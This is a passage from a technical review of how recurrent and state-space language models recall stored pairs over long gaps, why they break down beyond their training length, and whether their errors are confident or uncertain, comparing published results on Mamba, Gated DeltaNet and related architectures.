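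The same doubt applies to SchemaMem's advantage. In the smallest setting it took 88,667 steps on average, against 3,917 for Mamba-3 and 3,750 for Gated DeltaNet. Goo and colleagues leave open whether matched training would narrow the difference, so their comparison does not establish that the architecture alone preserves pairs better. The results do show that accuracy within the training range is a poor predictor of accuracy beyond it, since three runs of one architecture in one setting all passed 99% within the range but scored between 0.9% and 79% beyond it.

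### How often the models returned the default

The study does not count how often a query to a written address returned the default, but two of its results give indirect evidence. The first comes from an experiment on SchemaMem alone. The researchers reset every layer's angles to zero each time the model updated them. Accuracy on written values fell below 1% in all 27 networks, while accuracy on defaults averaged 99.5%. A network with an empty state can hardly tell written addresses from unwritten ones, so it must have returned the default for nearly every address.

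After a long gap, however, SchemaMem's state behaves differently from an empty one. With the state intact, accuracy on defaults fell from 99.8% at a gap of 384 to 64.2% at 1,536, and emptying the state brought it back to 99.5%. If the written values had only faded, the defaults would have stayed correct. The angles must have changed so that they produced wrong values even for unwritten addresses. Some of SchemaMem's errors on written values are therefore probably not defaults either.

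The other result is that two Gated DeltaNet runs scored far below chance. The worst, with 16 addresses and 8 values, got only 20 of 2,048 questions about older written values right, where blind guessing would get about 256. Suppose that this network had lost the written values completely, and that each of the seven values other than the default was equally likely to have been written. If the network returns the default on a share d of the questions, its accuracy is

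(1 − d)/7

An accuracy of 0.98% then means d = 0.93, so the network returned the default about 93% of the time. For the other run, with 8 addresses and 8 values, an accuracy of 3.0% gives 79%. These are estimates, and a different systematic error, such as always getting one bit wrong, could also push accuracy below chance. When a value had been overwritten, the network may also have returned the old value, but the study does not count how often this happened.

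The remaining runs do not allow such an estimate. With 8 addresses and 32 values, Gated DeltaNet got 97% of defaults and 21% of updated values right. This could mean that it returns to the default, or that it retains a trace that something was written but outputs a wrong value. Mamba-3 got only 55% of the defaults right in the same setting, so many of its answers were neither a written value nor a default.

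The models could well be confident when they wrongly return to the default. They answered at least 95% of default questions correctly in training, which rewards high confidence in such answers. If a written address has faded so far that the state looks like that of an unwritten one, the network will give the default as confidently as it does when the default is correct. This would be confident wrong recall, but nobody has tested this prediction on these models.

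### How a faded pair could still give a confident answer

Confident errors can also arise without defaults. In the earlier example with ten digits, rescaling the read turned a faint trace of a wrong value into a confident answer. Following one pair as the gap grows shows when this happens, though the calculation is an illustration and not a finding about any of the models above.

Take a memory with 64 possible values whose vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other. Every step multiplies the state by 0.99, so a pair stored with strength 1 has a strength of 0.99⁴⁰⁰ = 0.018 after 400 steps. Suppose that more recent writes, whose keys overlap slightly with the cue, contribute 0.05 of a single wrong value. The read is then

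o = 0.018 v(correct) + 0.05 v(wrong)

The network takes the dot product of the read with each value vector and multiplies it by 10 to get a score. The correct value scores 0.18, the wrong one 0.5 and the other 62 score 0. A softmax turns these nearly equal scores into nearly equal probabilities:

p(wrong) = e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^0.18 + 62) = 0.025

The model gives the correct value a probability of 0.018. This is an NLL of 3.99 nats, slightly better than the uniform baseline of 4.16. The model's answer is wrong, but its low confidence is a warning that the answer may be wrong.

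If the network rescales the read to length one before computing the scores, it divides by the read's length, √(0.018² + 0.05²) = 0.053, which raises the two contributions to 0.339 and 0.941. The scores become 3.39 and 9.41, the wrong value gets a probability of 0.993, and the NLL rises to 6.03 nats. The table repeats the calculation for shorter gaps with the same interference.

| Gap | Strength of the correct value | Top answer | Confidence, direct | NLL, direct | Confidence, rescaled | NLL, rescaled |
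|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.366 | correct | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.997 | 0.003 |
| 200 | 0.134 | correct | 0.06 | 2.87 | 0.992 | 0.008 |
| 300 | 0.049 | wrong | 0.025 | 3.69 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| 400 | 0.018 | wrong | 0.025 | 3.99 | 0.993 | 6.03 |

Rescaling does not change which value scores highest, so it does not affect accuracy. The highest-scoring value changes at a gap of about 298, where the correct value has faded to the strength of the interference. With rescaling, confidence is low only around that gap, then rises again for the wrong value. An experiment that tested only gaps of 200 and 400 would find high confidence at both but perfect accuracy only at 200.

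The result depends on the interference favoring one value. If interference of the same total length were spread evenly over the 63 wrong values, the correct value would still score highest at a gap of 400, with a confidence of only 0.13. Reading directly, without any rescaling, can also produce a confident error. A network that had learned to multiply by 200 instead of 10 would give the wrong value a confidence of 0.996. Real normalization layers also add a tiny constant before dividing, which limits how much they can enlarge a read that is close to zero.

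The decay rate of 0.99 is arbitrary, but at any constant rate, quadrupling the gap raises the surviving fraction to the fourth power. A memory that keeps 90% of a pair over the longest trained gap keeps 66% over four times that gap, but one that keeps 50% is left with 6%, and one that keeps 30% is left with less than 1%. All three could be perfectly accurate in training if interference was low enough. This may be one reason networks with the same accuracy at 384 steps differed so much at 1,536.

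### Which of the models normalise the read

Yang and colleagues' Gated DeltaNet includes the rescaling step from the illustration, but it then applies a gate, which can scale the result up or down, and an output layer. These later steps could change the outcome.

The standard Mamba-3 layer, from Lahoti and colleagues, normalises the vectors that act as key and query but drops the normalisation that Mamba-2 applied after the memory read. Each later block normalises its whole input, which also includes the representation of the current token, so a faint read stays faint relative to the rest.

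In SchemaMem, the read from a damaged memory can be as large as the read from a fresh one, so the size of the read is not a reliable warning of damage. This is true even though SchemaMem has no normalisation directly after the read, because its softmax weights always add up to one and angles do not shrink.

If real networks behave like the illustration, Gated DeltaNet should be more confident than Mamba-3 when both are wrong. The setting with 8 addresses and 8 values would be a good place to test this, because the two models had almost the same accuracy there at the longest gap. The models also differ in ways other than normalisation, so a cleaner test would compare a single architecture with and without it.

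Lahoti and colleagues made that change in hybrid models with 1.5 billion parameters, which have one attention layer for every five Mamba-3 layers. They trained on texts of 2,048 tokens and tested whether the models could find one stated fact in a text of 4,096 tokens. Adding a normalisation after the read raised accuracy from 36% to 100% on the easiest version of the task, from 9% to 96% on a harder one and from 9% to 57% on the hardest. The single-layer illustration does not predict this gain, since rescaling leaves the ranking of the values unchanged. But in a deep network, rescaling keeps the input to later layers at the size it had in training, which may help those layers use a faded memory. The same step could improve recall at long gaps and also make the remaining errors more confident. Lahoti and colleagues measured only accuracy, so checking the effect on confidence would require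 measuring the probabilities.

### Scattered facts and a logarithmic memory

Lim and Yoon (2026), in *Naju*, ran a similar test on other architectures. They scattered 32 facts over a sequence, separated by padding, and asked for one of them at the end. There were 16 possible values, so chance accuracy is 0.06. They trained on sequences of 512 tokens and tested on up to 2,048, which made both the sequence and the gap up to four times as long but kept the number of facts the same. They too report accuracy but not confidence. The table gives averages over five training runs.

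| Model | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLSTM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Naju | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| RetNet | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Mamba | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

RetNet is the clearest case of a model that learned the task and then failed at longer gaps. Its state decays at a fixed rate regardless of the token, so it keeps decaying during padding. Mamba-2 had a similar accuracy at the longer gap, 0.33, but it was already weak at the trained length, where its runs varied widely (standard deviation 0.35). Its low accuracy therefore reflects both failed training and failure at long gaps.

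Naju, the architecture that Lim and Yoon propose, shows that a model with decay can pass this test. It has separate gates for keeping old content and writing new content, and the keep gate starts training at about 0.993. At that rate, only about a millionth of a stored pair would remain after 2,048 steps, so training must have moved the gate much closer to 1, at least for padding or in part of the state. State size again does not explain the differences between Mamba-2, xLSTM and Naju, because all three had 16,384 numbers per layer.

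A test of log-linear attention is harder to interpret. This architecture keeps several states instead of one, with recent tokens in small groups and older tokens in larger ones, and the number of states grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. A set of weights determines how much each state contributes to the read. In *Adaptive Memory Decay for Log-Linear Attention*, Amin, Li and colleagues (2026) used a small network to compute these weights for each token. They trained on recall sequences of 128 tokens and tested on 256. Accuracy was 33.2% with the new weights and 3.3% with the original ones. They did not measure confidence either.

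Low accuracy at 256 tokens could arise because doubling the length gives the model a memory level that it hardly used in training, but failed training could explain it equally well. When Amin and colleagues trained their own version 33 times with different seeds and network sizes, 6 runs never learned the task and scored between 3.2% and 3.4%, about the same as the original model on the longer sequences. Most of the other runs scored around 99%. The 33.2% for the new weights could therefore be an average over one run that worked and two that failed. Their results for the original weights at the trained length are also inconsistent. For 32 pairs, they give a mean of 2.9% over five runs and a best run of 99.3%, but a single run at 99.3% would bring the mean to almost 20%. Without the accuracy of each run at both lengths, the test cannot show how much of the failure is due to the longer gap.

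## State-space language models run past their training length

The experiments on small models reported accuracy without probabilities. Studies of language models often report negative log-likelihood (NLL) instead, which depends on the probabilities but is averaged over ordinary text, where few tokens require recall. These studies show that many recurrent language models break down on texts longer than those in training, though their explanations differ. It is harder to tell whether the models are confident when they break down.

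Most of this work concerns state-space models, a family of fixed-state recurrent models with a decaying state that includes Mamba and Mamba-2.

### Perplexity by position

Perplexity by position is the exponential of the NLL at each position t in the text, averaged over many texts:

PPL(t) = exp(E[−ln q(xₜ | x₀, …, xₜ₋₁)])

Here q is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next.

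*LongSSM* (Wang, 2024) shows that this curve never rises for an ideal model if the statistics of the text do not depend on position. Predicting the tenth token from the nine before it cannot be harder than predicting it from only the last eight, because the model could ignore the extra token. Predicting it from the last eight is the same problem as predicting the ninth token from the first eight. A rise in the curve therefore shows a flaw in the model, provided that the text does not get harder towards the end. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu use a strict criterion based on this idea. They say a model generalises to a given length if its perplexity reaches its lowest value within the training length and never rises above that value afterwards.

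Many models fail when run past their training length. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tested the published Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 models, whose training length they give as 2,048 tokens. They also tested models with gated linear attention (GLA), a recurrent architecture with learned decay, which they trained on 512-token sequences. Perplexity diverged beyond the training length. When they trained models from scratch at several context lengths, shorter training contexts made the failure worse, and larger models needed longer contexts to avoid it.

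Training on more text also worsened the failure at longer lengths. Under the Chinchilla rule, a common guide to how much training text a model of a given size needs, a Mamba-2 model with 85 million parameters should be trained on about 1.7 billion tokens. With a training context of 1,024 tokens, this model failed at longer lengths only after training on more than 7.5 times that amount. A longer warm-up, the initial phase in which the learning rate rises, also hurt generalisation in a smaller model. This resembles overfitting, but to the training length rather than the training texts.

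### States that training never reached

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu argue that training shapes a model's output only on the states that occur during training. They explain the failure with a specific form of this argument, the unexplored states hypothesis. A model that always starts from an empty state and reads T tokens is trained only on the states at positions 0 to T − 1. With enough training, it overfits to these states and performs poorly on later ones if their distribution differs.

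The state does change past the training length. In the published Mamba-2 model with 130 million parameters, the standard deviation of the state's entries was almost twice as large at position 8,192 as at position 2,048. A few heads in particular layers caused most of this growth, while the majority stayed stable. (A head is one of several memories that work side by side in a layer.)

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu reject the explanation that the state's growth itself causes the failure. After a short additional training called state passing, the same model had a larger state at almost every position, yet its perplexity stayed low on long texts. The difference was that the size of its state no longer drifted after position 2,048.

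The architecture is another reason to doubt that size alone matters. Mamba-2 normalises what it reads from the state, so if every head doubled, the normalisation would largely cancel the change. Uneven growth would still change how much each head contributes relative to the others. Suppose a layer normalises two heads together and each contributes 1 to the read, at right angles to the other. After the read is rescaled to length one, each contributes 0.71. If one head grows to 4, the other's contribution falls to 0.24, although its stored content has not changed.

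To find out which tokens influence the output on a long text, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu introduce Effective Remembrance. They run the model once on the whole text up to position T and once on only the part from position t onwards, and compare the two predictions:

EffRem_T(t) = ½ Σₓ |q(x | x₀…T) − q(x | xₜ…T)|

The sum is over every token in the vocabulary. The result is 0 if removing the first t tokens doesn't change the prediction, and 1 if the two predictions have no overlap. In ordinary text, tokens thousands of positions back should rarely matter much, so the value should be close to 0 when t is small.

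For the largest Mamba-2 model tested, with 1.3 billion parameters, the value was high even for small t. Removing the first few tokens of an 8,192-token text substantially changed the prediction at the end. The strong effect of these early tokens, rather than simple forgetting, was spoiling predictions that depended mainly on recent words. After state passing, the values were lower, particularly for the earliest tokens.

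Effective Remembrance measures the influence of earlier text, not correct recall. A high value is desirable when the text begins with a number that the model must repeat at the end. The measure also cannot distinguish confident errors from unsure answers. Suppose the model, given only the recent text, puts a probability of 0.97 on one token out of 50,000. Effective Remembrance is 0.97 whether the full text makes the model put 0.97 on a different token or spread its probability evenly over all 50,000.

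### Starting each sequence from a used state

If the hypothesis is correct, training on short texts should be enough, provided the model starts them in the kinds of state that long texts produce. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tested this by training the published Mamba-2 models for 100 more steps, about 0.02% of their original training, with four ways of setting the initial state. The table shows the effect on perplexity in texts of up to 32,000 tokens.

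| Intervention | Initial state | 370M | 780M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Gaussian noise of fixed variance | Slightly better | Fails | Fails |
| Fitted noise | Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of real final states | Much better | Much better | Fails |
| State passing | Final state of a different sequence | Generalises | Generalises | Generalises |
| Truncated backpropagation through time | Final state of the previous chunk of the same text | Generalises | Generalises | Generalises |

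Results were better when the initial states more closely resembled real ones. Fitted noise matches the average and spread of each head's entries but draws every entry independently. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu suspect that this is why it failed on the largest model, whose state entries probably depend more strongly on one another. Truncated backpropagation through time splits a long text into chunks and passes the state from each chunk to the next, but no training signal flows back between chunks. It worked about as well as state passing, which uses unrelated texts, so reading long texts in order was not essential.

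After 500 steps of state passing, about 0.1% of the original training, models trained on 2,000-token sequences ran to 128,000 tokens without a rise in perplexity. The researchers reset the state to empty at random for one sequence in ten, so that the model would still work without earlier text. A state therefore passed through an average of ten sequences, or about 20,000 tokens, between resets. The models remained stable well beyond that average length.

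Wang had already tried carrying the state over in 2024. A small Mamba model trained on only 32 tokens at a time had difficulty beyond 1,024 tokens when each sequence started from an empty state, but reached 32,768 when each started from the previous state. Wang explains this with a simplified linear model, whose memory of an input s steps ago is a sum of exponentials in s. Training on T steps fits this sum only up to s = T. Substituting u = e⁻ˢ turns the exponentials into powers of u, so using the model at longer gaps is like extending a fitted polynomial beyond its data, which often produces large errors. Carrying the state over also made training unstable for a 140-million-parameter model of another state-space type.

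Low perplexity does not prove that a model remembers the beginning of a long text, because a model that ignored everything more than 2,048 tokens back would also have low perplexity. State passing might even encourage models to ignore earlier tokens, since the state it passes on comes from an unrelated text and contains nothing useful. The GLA models moved in this direction, and after state passing, tokens more than 512 positions back had little effect on their output.

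Buitrago Ruiz and Gu therefore also tested recall with the passkey task, in which a model has to repeat a five-digit number hidden among repeated filler sentences. They trained Mamba-2 models on 2,048-token versions of this task, with and without fitted noise. They avoided state passing because a passkey text ends right after the answer, so its final state may be an unsuitable starting point. With fitted noise, models solved the task on texts at least twice as long as with ordinary training, and the 780-million-parameter model was perfectly accurate at 256,000 tokens, recalling passkeys over gaps far longer than any in training.

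Results were similar on BABILong, a benchmark of questions about facts scattered through long texts. State passing and truncated backpropagation improved the 780-million-parameter model both with a few examples in the prompt and after training on the task, with reasonable performance up to 256,000 tokens. In a copying task, a small Mamba-2 model trained on strings of 50 to 100 characters got 27% of the characters right in strings of 300, and 47% with state passing. All these tests measured accuracy, not confidence. The passkey task also demands little of the memory, because its repeated filler adds little new information.

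### Stuffed Mamba and the state that never learned to forget

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had already studied the same breakdown in *Stuffed Mamba* and proposed a different cause. They tested the published Mamba-2 models on passkeys at many depths in the text. Except for the smallest model, recall was nearly perfect within 8,000 tokens. Beyond 16,000, it was poor or zero for every size. Chen, Zhang and colleagues give the models' training length as 8,000 tokens, while Buitrago Ruiz and Gu give it as 2,048. If the lower figure is right, most of the models still had nearly perfect recall at about four times their training length.

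On the longest texts, the models failed even when the passkey was close to the end. Fading cannot explain these failures, because the gap was short and a decaying memory gives recent tokens the greatest weight, so it should lose them last. The difference was that more text came before the passkey. A user who tests only the gap between storing and asking would miss this failure.

Chen and colleagues blame interference from old tokens that the model should have forgotten. In one layer of the 370-million-parameter model, three of the first eight heads kept more than 99.7% of the first token's strength after 8,000 tokens. At that rate, a head would still keep about 98.8% after 32,000. The model has a decay gate, but it has little effect in these heads. This does no harm within the training length, because the state has enough capacity, but interference builds up on longer texts.

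They then forced the model to forget, without retraining it. One method multiplied each decay factor by 0.9999 and each write by 0.75. The change to the decay looks tiny, but over 8,192 tokens it reduces an old pair to 44% of its former strength. A second method turned the state into a sliding window. Because the state S is a weighted sum of everything written, subtracting the faded state from r steps ago leaves exactly the part written in the last r steps:

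S(last r tokens) = Sₜ − (αₜ₋ᵣ₊₁ · … · αₜ) Sₜ₋ᵣ

Both methods reduced the loss on long texts, though the first made the model worse on short ones.

According to Chen and colleagues, the models never learned to forget because their states were too large for the training length. If everything in a training text fits into the state, forgetting brings no benefit. Two findings support this. A model trained on 512 tokens could at first recall passkeys in somewhat longer texts, but gradually lost this ability while its recall within 512 tokens improved. They also found that each state size needed a minimum training length before the model forgot robustly. They fitted the threshold with

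T_forget = 5.172 N − 4.469

with T in thousands of tokens and N in millions of numbers in the state. The 370-million-parameter model has a state of 12.9 million numbers, so it would need about 62,000 tokens. The formula cannot hold for very small states, since it gives a negative length for one of 0.8 million numbers.

Forgetting did not prevent the same model from recalling passkeys almost perfectly at 256,000 tokens after continued training on longer texts. Chen and colleagues report that the maximum text length for accurate passkey recall grew exponentially with state size. This is plausible when the filler repeats and the memory has to keep only one number.

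### Is the state too large, or only unfamiliar?

Both accounts predict that extra training on short texts will hurt and that longer training texts and forced forgetting will help. The sliding window does not distinguish them either, because it removes interference but also gives the model the same kind of state as reading r tokens from an empty start, which occurs in training.

The unexplored states hypothesis and the capacity account differ on whether a model needs long training texts. If models with large states learn to forget only when trained on texts longer than about 62,000 tokens, 100 training steps on 2,048-token texts should not repair the 370-million-parameter model. State passing repaired it with that much training, without changing the size of the state. This is the best evidence for the unexplored states hypothesis over a strict version of the capacity account.

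However, the two groups used different tests. Chen and colleagues counted a model as forgetting robustly only if its loss on texts of a million tokens never exceeded twice its maximum loss within the training length. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tested up to 128,000 tokens. Chen and colleagues also carried the state through 12 sequences by default in training, and still found a threshold. Training with a carried-over initial state may therefore be enough for moderate lengths but not for a million tokens.

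The accounts may also describe the same process at different stages. A state that keeps nearly everything will drift toward values the model didn't encounter in training as more text arrives. A model trained starting from states left over from earlier text can learn to stop this drift by forgetting. The lower Effective Remembrance after state passing is consistent with this explanation.

Later experiments cast doubt on the role of state size. In *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction* (2026), Mamba models read pieces of an image and reconstructed it. The number of pieces in training strongly affected how well the models handled longer inputs, but state size had no observable effect. An image task may place different demands on memory than text does, so this result does not refute the threshold in language models.

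*Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (Schnurr, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2026) reports results that are harder for both accounts to explain. The models read labelled rows of a table and classify new ones. All the recurrent models got worse beyond roughly two to four times the 1,000 rows used in training. A test with an oracle for the hidden state showed that the state was large enough, and state passing did not solve the problem. In the deeper layers, the direction of the state drifted. In DeltaNet, the write strength β had also overfit to the training length, and reducing it over time made the model more stable.

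That remedy suits tables better than associative recall. All rows of a table are evidence about the same rule, so a late row can safely change the state less than an early one, but in associative recall a pair stored late needs to be written as strongly as any other. The failure of state passing is more relevant here, because it shows that training with realistic states does not fix every recurrent model.

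### Overfitting to length without a recurrent state

Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) found in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* that transformers also lose their ability to handle long texts as training continues, even though they have no recurrent state to drift. Weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a network's weights small, made them lose this ability faster. State drift may therefore be only one form of a more general overfitting to length.

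Dropout, which sets random entries of a network's internal vectors to zero during training, had the opposite effect when the researchers applied it in the right place. It is usually applied before a normalisation step, which makes the average size of the next layer's input differ between training and use. The researchers moved it after the normalisation and also developed a variant that corrects the spread of the values.

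The 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 was trained further and tested on a simple needle task, which asks for one item stated in a long text. The percentages measure correct recall, not confidence.

| Continued training | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| With weight decay | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Dropout before normalisation | 100 | 11.8 | 0 |
| Dropout after normalisation | 100 | 100 | 22.8 |
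| Corrected dropout | 100 | 100 | 45.0 |

The original model's collapse between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens matches what Chen and colleagues saw, although Vasylenko and colleagues treat 2,000 tokens as its training length. On RULER, a benchmark with more varied and harder tasks, the same model's score fell from 38.3 at 2,000 tokens to 14.3 at 4,000. A perfect needle score at a given length therefore doesn't show that the model's memory works in general at that length.

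Dropout may help in a similar way to state passing, because both disturb what the later layers receive during training and so make them depend less on the exact conditions of short texts. Vasylenko and colleagues did not test whether dropout also stops the state from drifting.

### Which recurrences hold up at greater lengths

*Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026) compared architectures in block-diffusion models, which generate text a block at a time by gradually removing noise. All were trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens and recalled passkeys almost perfectly within that length. At 2,000 tokens, accuracy was 76% with Mamba layers, 53% with a mixture of Mamba and attention, and 12% with attention alone. At 16,000 tokens, even Mamba recalled only 22% of the passkeys, and attention alone recalled none. Mamba's recurrent state did better because the attention layers had not been trained on positions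 past 1,024.

In Jiang (2026), *Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models*, a Gated DeltaNet learned to store 128 pairs in sequences of about 1,000 tokens. Jiang then tested its recall on longer sequences with more queries but the same number of pairs. At 128,000 tokens, accuracy was 25.6%, where chance is below 1%. Since the number of pairs stayed the same, the model must have failed to keep them or to read them.

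Jiang traces part of the problem to the training signal. When a model answers a query wrongly, the correction passes back through every step to the moment of storage, and it can shrink or grow on the way. Rescaling the correction at intervals, without changing its direction, raised accuracy at 128,000 tokens to 41.7%. Jiang chose the settings on the same range of lengths used for testing, so the gain may be somewhat overstated.

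Jiang trained a larger model on real text, using 4,000-token sequences, and measured negative log-likelihood (NLL) on sequences of up to 128,000 tokens. On books at 128,000 tokens, the new method reduced NLL by 0.006 nats over all tokens and by 0.015 nats on tokens that benefit from distant context. On government reports at 32,000 tokens, the corresponding reductions were 0.010 and 0.044 nats. As in the earlier examples, averaging over all tokens dilutes changes in recall.

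Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, studied recurrence in depth, where a network applies the same layers repeatedly to one input. They trained transformers of this kind to track coloured balls through 2 to 10 swaps between five owners. With 11 to 19 swaps, a small recurrent model named all five final colours correctly in 90.6% of cases, compared with 28.1% for a non-recurrent model that used a similar amount of computation. With 20 to 40 swaps, the small recurrent model fell to 4.6%, and a larger one reached 35.1%. Beyond 40 swaps, all the models were close to chance. Good results depended on writing each swap as a single token without an absolute position.

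*LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) links success at greater depth to forgetting. Every model that kept working beyond its trained depth halved a small error within six repeats, while models whose state did not decay needed at least 32. This resembles Chen and colleagues' argument about forgetting, but a memory that quickly removes errors may also remove stored pairs. The models had no recall task, and their fast-decaying memory did not serve as a long-term store. For recall, a recurrence has to damp errors while preserving the stored pair.

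### What a rise in perplexity proves

Rising perplexity shows that the model gives less probability to the tokens that actually follow, but not whether that probability has spread over many other tokens or concentrated on a wrong one. If perplexity rises from 10 within the training length to 30 beyond it, average NLL rises from 2.30 to 3.40 nats per token. The same rise could occur because the model is less sure of every prediction, adding 1.10 nats to each, or because four fifths of its predictions are as good as before and the rest are confidently wrong, adding 5.5 nats to each of those.

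Comparing a model's loss with that of a uniform guess rarely shows whether the model is unsure or overconfident, because the uniform loss is so high. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it is 10.8 nats, a perplexity of 50,000. At a length of 128,000 tokens, Jiang's model without rescaling had a loss of 6.46 nats, a perplexity of about 640, on the tokens in books that benefit from distant context. Either an unsure model or an overconfident one could have that loss.

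Measuring entropy at each position would distinguish a model that becomes unsure, whose entropy rises along with its NLL, from one that makes confident errors, whose entropy stays low. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) compares entropy with NLL for different amounts of preceding text, from 16 tokens to about 100 kilobytes. With more preceding text, the models' entropy fell by about 0.9 to 1.0 nats per token. Their NLL was never more than 4% above their entropy, so their growing confidence was justified on average.

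That result concerns models whose predictions improve with more text, so it is not evidence about a recurrent model whose predictions get worse. Neither Buitrago Ruiz and Gu nor Chen and colleagues reports entropy or confidence. The data would be easy to obtain, because computing Effective Remembrance already requires the full set of next-token probabilities, from which entropy can be calculated directly.

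Some overconfidence seems likely because training does not constrain confidence in unfamiliar states, and an ordinary state-space model keeps no separate record of how reliable its memory is. The models in *Kalman Delta Networks* (2026) do track the uncertainty of what they store. State passing might reduce overconfidence, since it lets training penalise confident errors made from states carried over from earlier sequences. The perplexity curves cannot confirm these predictions.

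The passkey results do not show whether the model is confidently wrong or unsure either. A model that has lost a five-digit passkey and guesses each digit at random is right once in 100,000 attempts, so an unsure model would be expected to score zero, just as a confidently wrong one would. The negative log-likelihood of the correct digits would distinguish the two, since it is 2.30 nats per digit for random guessing and far higher for a confident error.

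## Recall across distractors, and how training on varied gaps restores it

The language models in the previous section recalled well within their training length and failed beyond it. Boesch and Wee found that small recurrent networks can also fail at gaps they were trained on. Their experiments test whether a model can learn to recall across a gap, not how it handles gaps longer than those in training. Varying the gaps in training was enough to restore recall, which is hard to reconcile with the view that recurrent memory simply fades.

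### Four pairs among distractors

Boesch and Wee first measured how many cue-value pairs a model could hold without distractors. Each sequence listed the pairs and then the cues, and the model filled in the value after each cue. With 32 pairs, a Gated DeltaNet with a short convolution recalled 98.3% of the values, averaged over ten runs, although its state had only 1,024 numbers. Without the convolution, accuracy was 51.8% at the same learning rate and 87.0% at the best of three rates.

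They then cut the load to 4 pairs and placed distractors, tokens in the same format as the task, between the pairs and a single cue at the end. The table gives the accuracy of two-layer models, averaged over five runs. RWKV-7 is another recurrent architecture that combines decay with a form of the delta rule.

| Model | Length 64 | Length 128 | Length 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
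| Gated DeltaNet with convolution | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.017 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| RWKV-7 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

All 45 recurrent runs scored near chance (1/54, or 0.019), ranging from 0.014 to 0.023. They failed within the training distribution, and at length 64 the gap was only tens of tokens.

The number of stored pairs does not explain the failure. Gated DeltaNet had held 32 pairs, eight times as many as in this test. The evidence is weaker for the other two, which recalled only about 59% and 65% of the values with 32 pairs, but both had perfect recall with 8 pairs, still twice as many as in this test.

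Boesch and Wee attribute the failure to interference. If a model writes everything it reads, later writes interfere with the four stored pairs, so the model has to learn to store the pairs and ignore the distractors. They suspect that one answer at the end of a long sequence gives training too little information about which writes to suppress.

The experiments measured accuracy, not confidence. These models may well be unsure, because they failed at gaps within the training range, where training penalises confident errors. Without any memory of the pairs, they can do no better than guess uniformly, which gives a loss of ln 54, or 3.99 nats. A model that fails only at gaps beyond that range could be much more confident at the same accuracy.

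### Training on short gaps as well as long ones

The remedy is a distance curriculum, in which Boesch and Wee drew the gap for each training batch at random between zero and the maximum. They always tested at the maximum. In one case, accuracy rose from 0.021 to 1.000 with the same architecture. The table shows how often Gated DeltaNet succeeded at length 64, counting accuracy above 0.8 as success.

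| Gap in training | Cues with a training signal | Direction of reading | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the maximum | 1 | Both | 0 of 5 |
| Always the maximum | 4 | Both | 1 of 10 |
| Varied | 1 | Both | 7 of 10 |
| Varied | 4 | Both | 6 of 10 |
| Varied | 4 | Forward only | 5 of 10 |

The main comparison is 7 of 10 against 1 of 10 (p = 0.02), but the two conditions differ in the number of cues as well as in the gaps. With four cues in both, the result is 6 against 1 (p = 0.06). The evidence for varied gaps is still fairly good, since they did better in every comparison. The evidence that too few training signals caused the failure is poor, because asking about four pairs instead of one hardly helped.

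A model that reads in both directions has a second state, which starts from the end of the sequence and processes the cue before the distractors. This could make the task easier, but the forward-only model also succeeded in half of its runs.

Varied gaps probably help because the shortest ones are easy. At a gap of zero, the model can learn to store and read a pair without protecting it from distractors. Slightly longer gaps teach it to ignore a few distractors, and it can then learn to ignore more. This would also explain why uniformly drawn gaps become less useful in long sequences. About 18% of batches have a gap below 10 when the maximum gap is 54, but only 4% do when it is 246.

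At length 256, training on uniformly drawn gaps failed in all nine runs. A timed schedule, which started with short gaps and gradually raised the maximum, succeeded in four of five runs. At length 512, the timed schedule failed in all six runs, with accuracy at chance. This schedule raises the maximum whether or not the model has learned the current gaps, so a model that learns slowly spends the rest of its training on questions it cannot answer. Boesch and Wee then raised the maximum only while a running estimate of accuracy stayed above 0.6, and all six runs succeeded, with accuracies between 0.825 and 0.993.

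The runs at length 256 used harder distractors, which repeated the four stored keys with new values, though the correct answer was still the first value. A full delta-rule write replaces the old value with the distractor's, so the next read returns the wrong value as strongly as it would have returned the right one. At length 64, models trained on the gradual schedule still learned to keep the first value in 9 of 10 runs. Boesch and Wee suggest that the first layer records that a key already has a value, so that the second can avoid storing the new one, but they did not test this. If that protection stopped working at an untrained gap, the strength of the read would not reveal the error.

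Attention's perfect score came from sequences with a fixed layout, and attention models also had trouble training when the gaps varied. Those with absolute positions failed in all five runs, while those with rotary positions, which depend on the distance between tokens, succeeded in 6 of 10.

### The curriculum in larger models, and at longer gaps

*DreamingGoose* (Boesch, Wee and Stranzl, 2026) converted attention-based language models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters into recurrent ones. The original models scored between 0.34 and 0.58 on a recall test, and the converted ones scored 0.000. Further training on text did not restore recall. Adding recall questions in which the gap between storing and asking grew on a timed schedule produced one partial success in three runs of the smaller model, with an average accuracy of 0.55. When the gap grew only while accuracy held, the same three random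 seeds reached 0.97 to 0.98. Two of three runs of the larger model also succeeded, and the third had not learned by the end of its training.

The success of such a schedule depends on its threshold. Boesch and colleagues tried it on a harder version of the task, in which each batch drew its keys and values afresh from a shared pool of tokens. With a threshold of 0.6, accuracy never rose high enough for the gap to grow. With 0.25, the gap grew too early and recall collapsed, and the model never recovered because the schedule could not shorten the gap again. With a schedule that could, the model solved the version with 128 tokens after about 13,000 steps.

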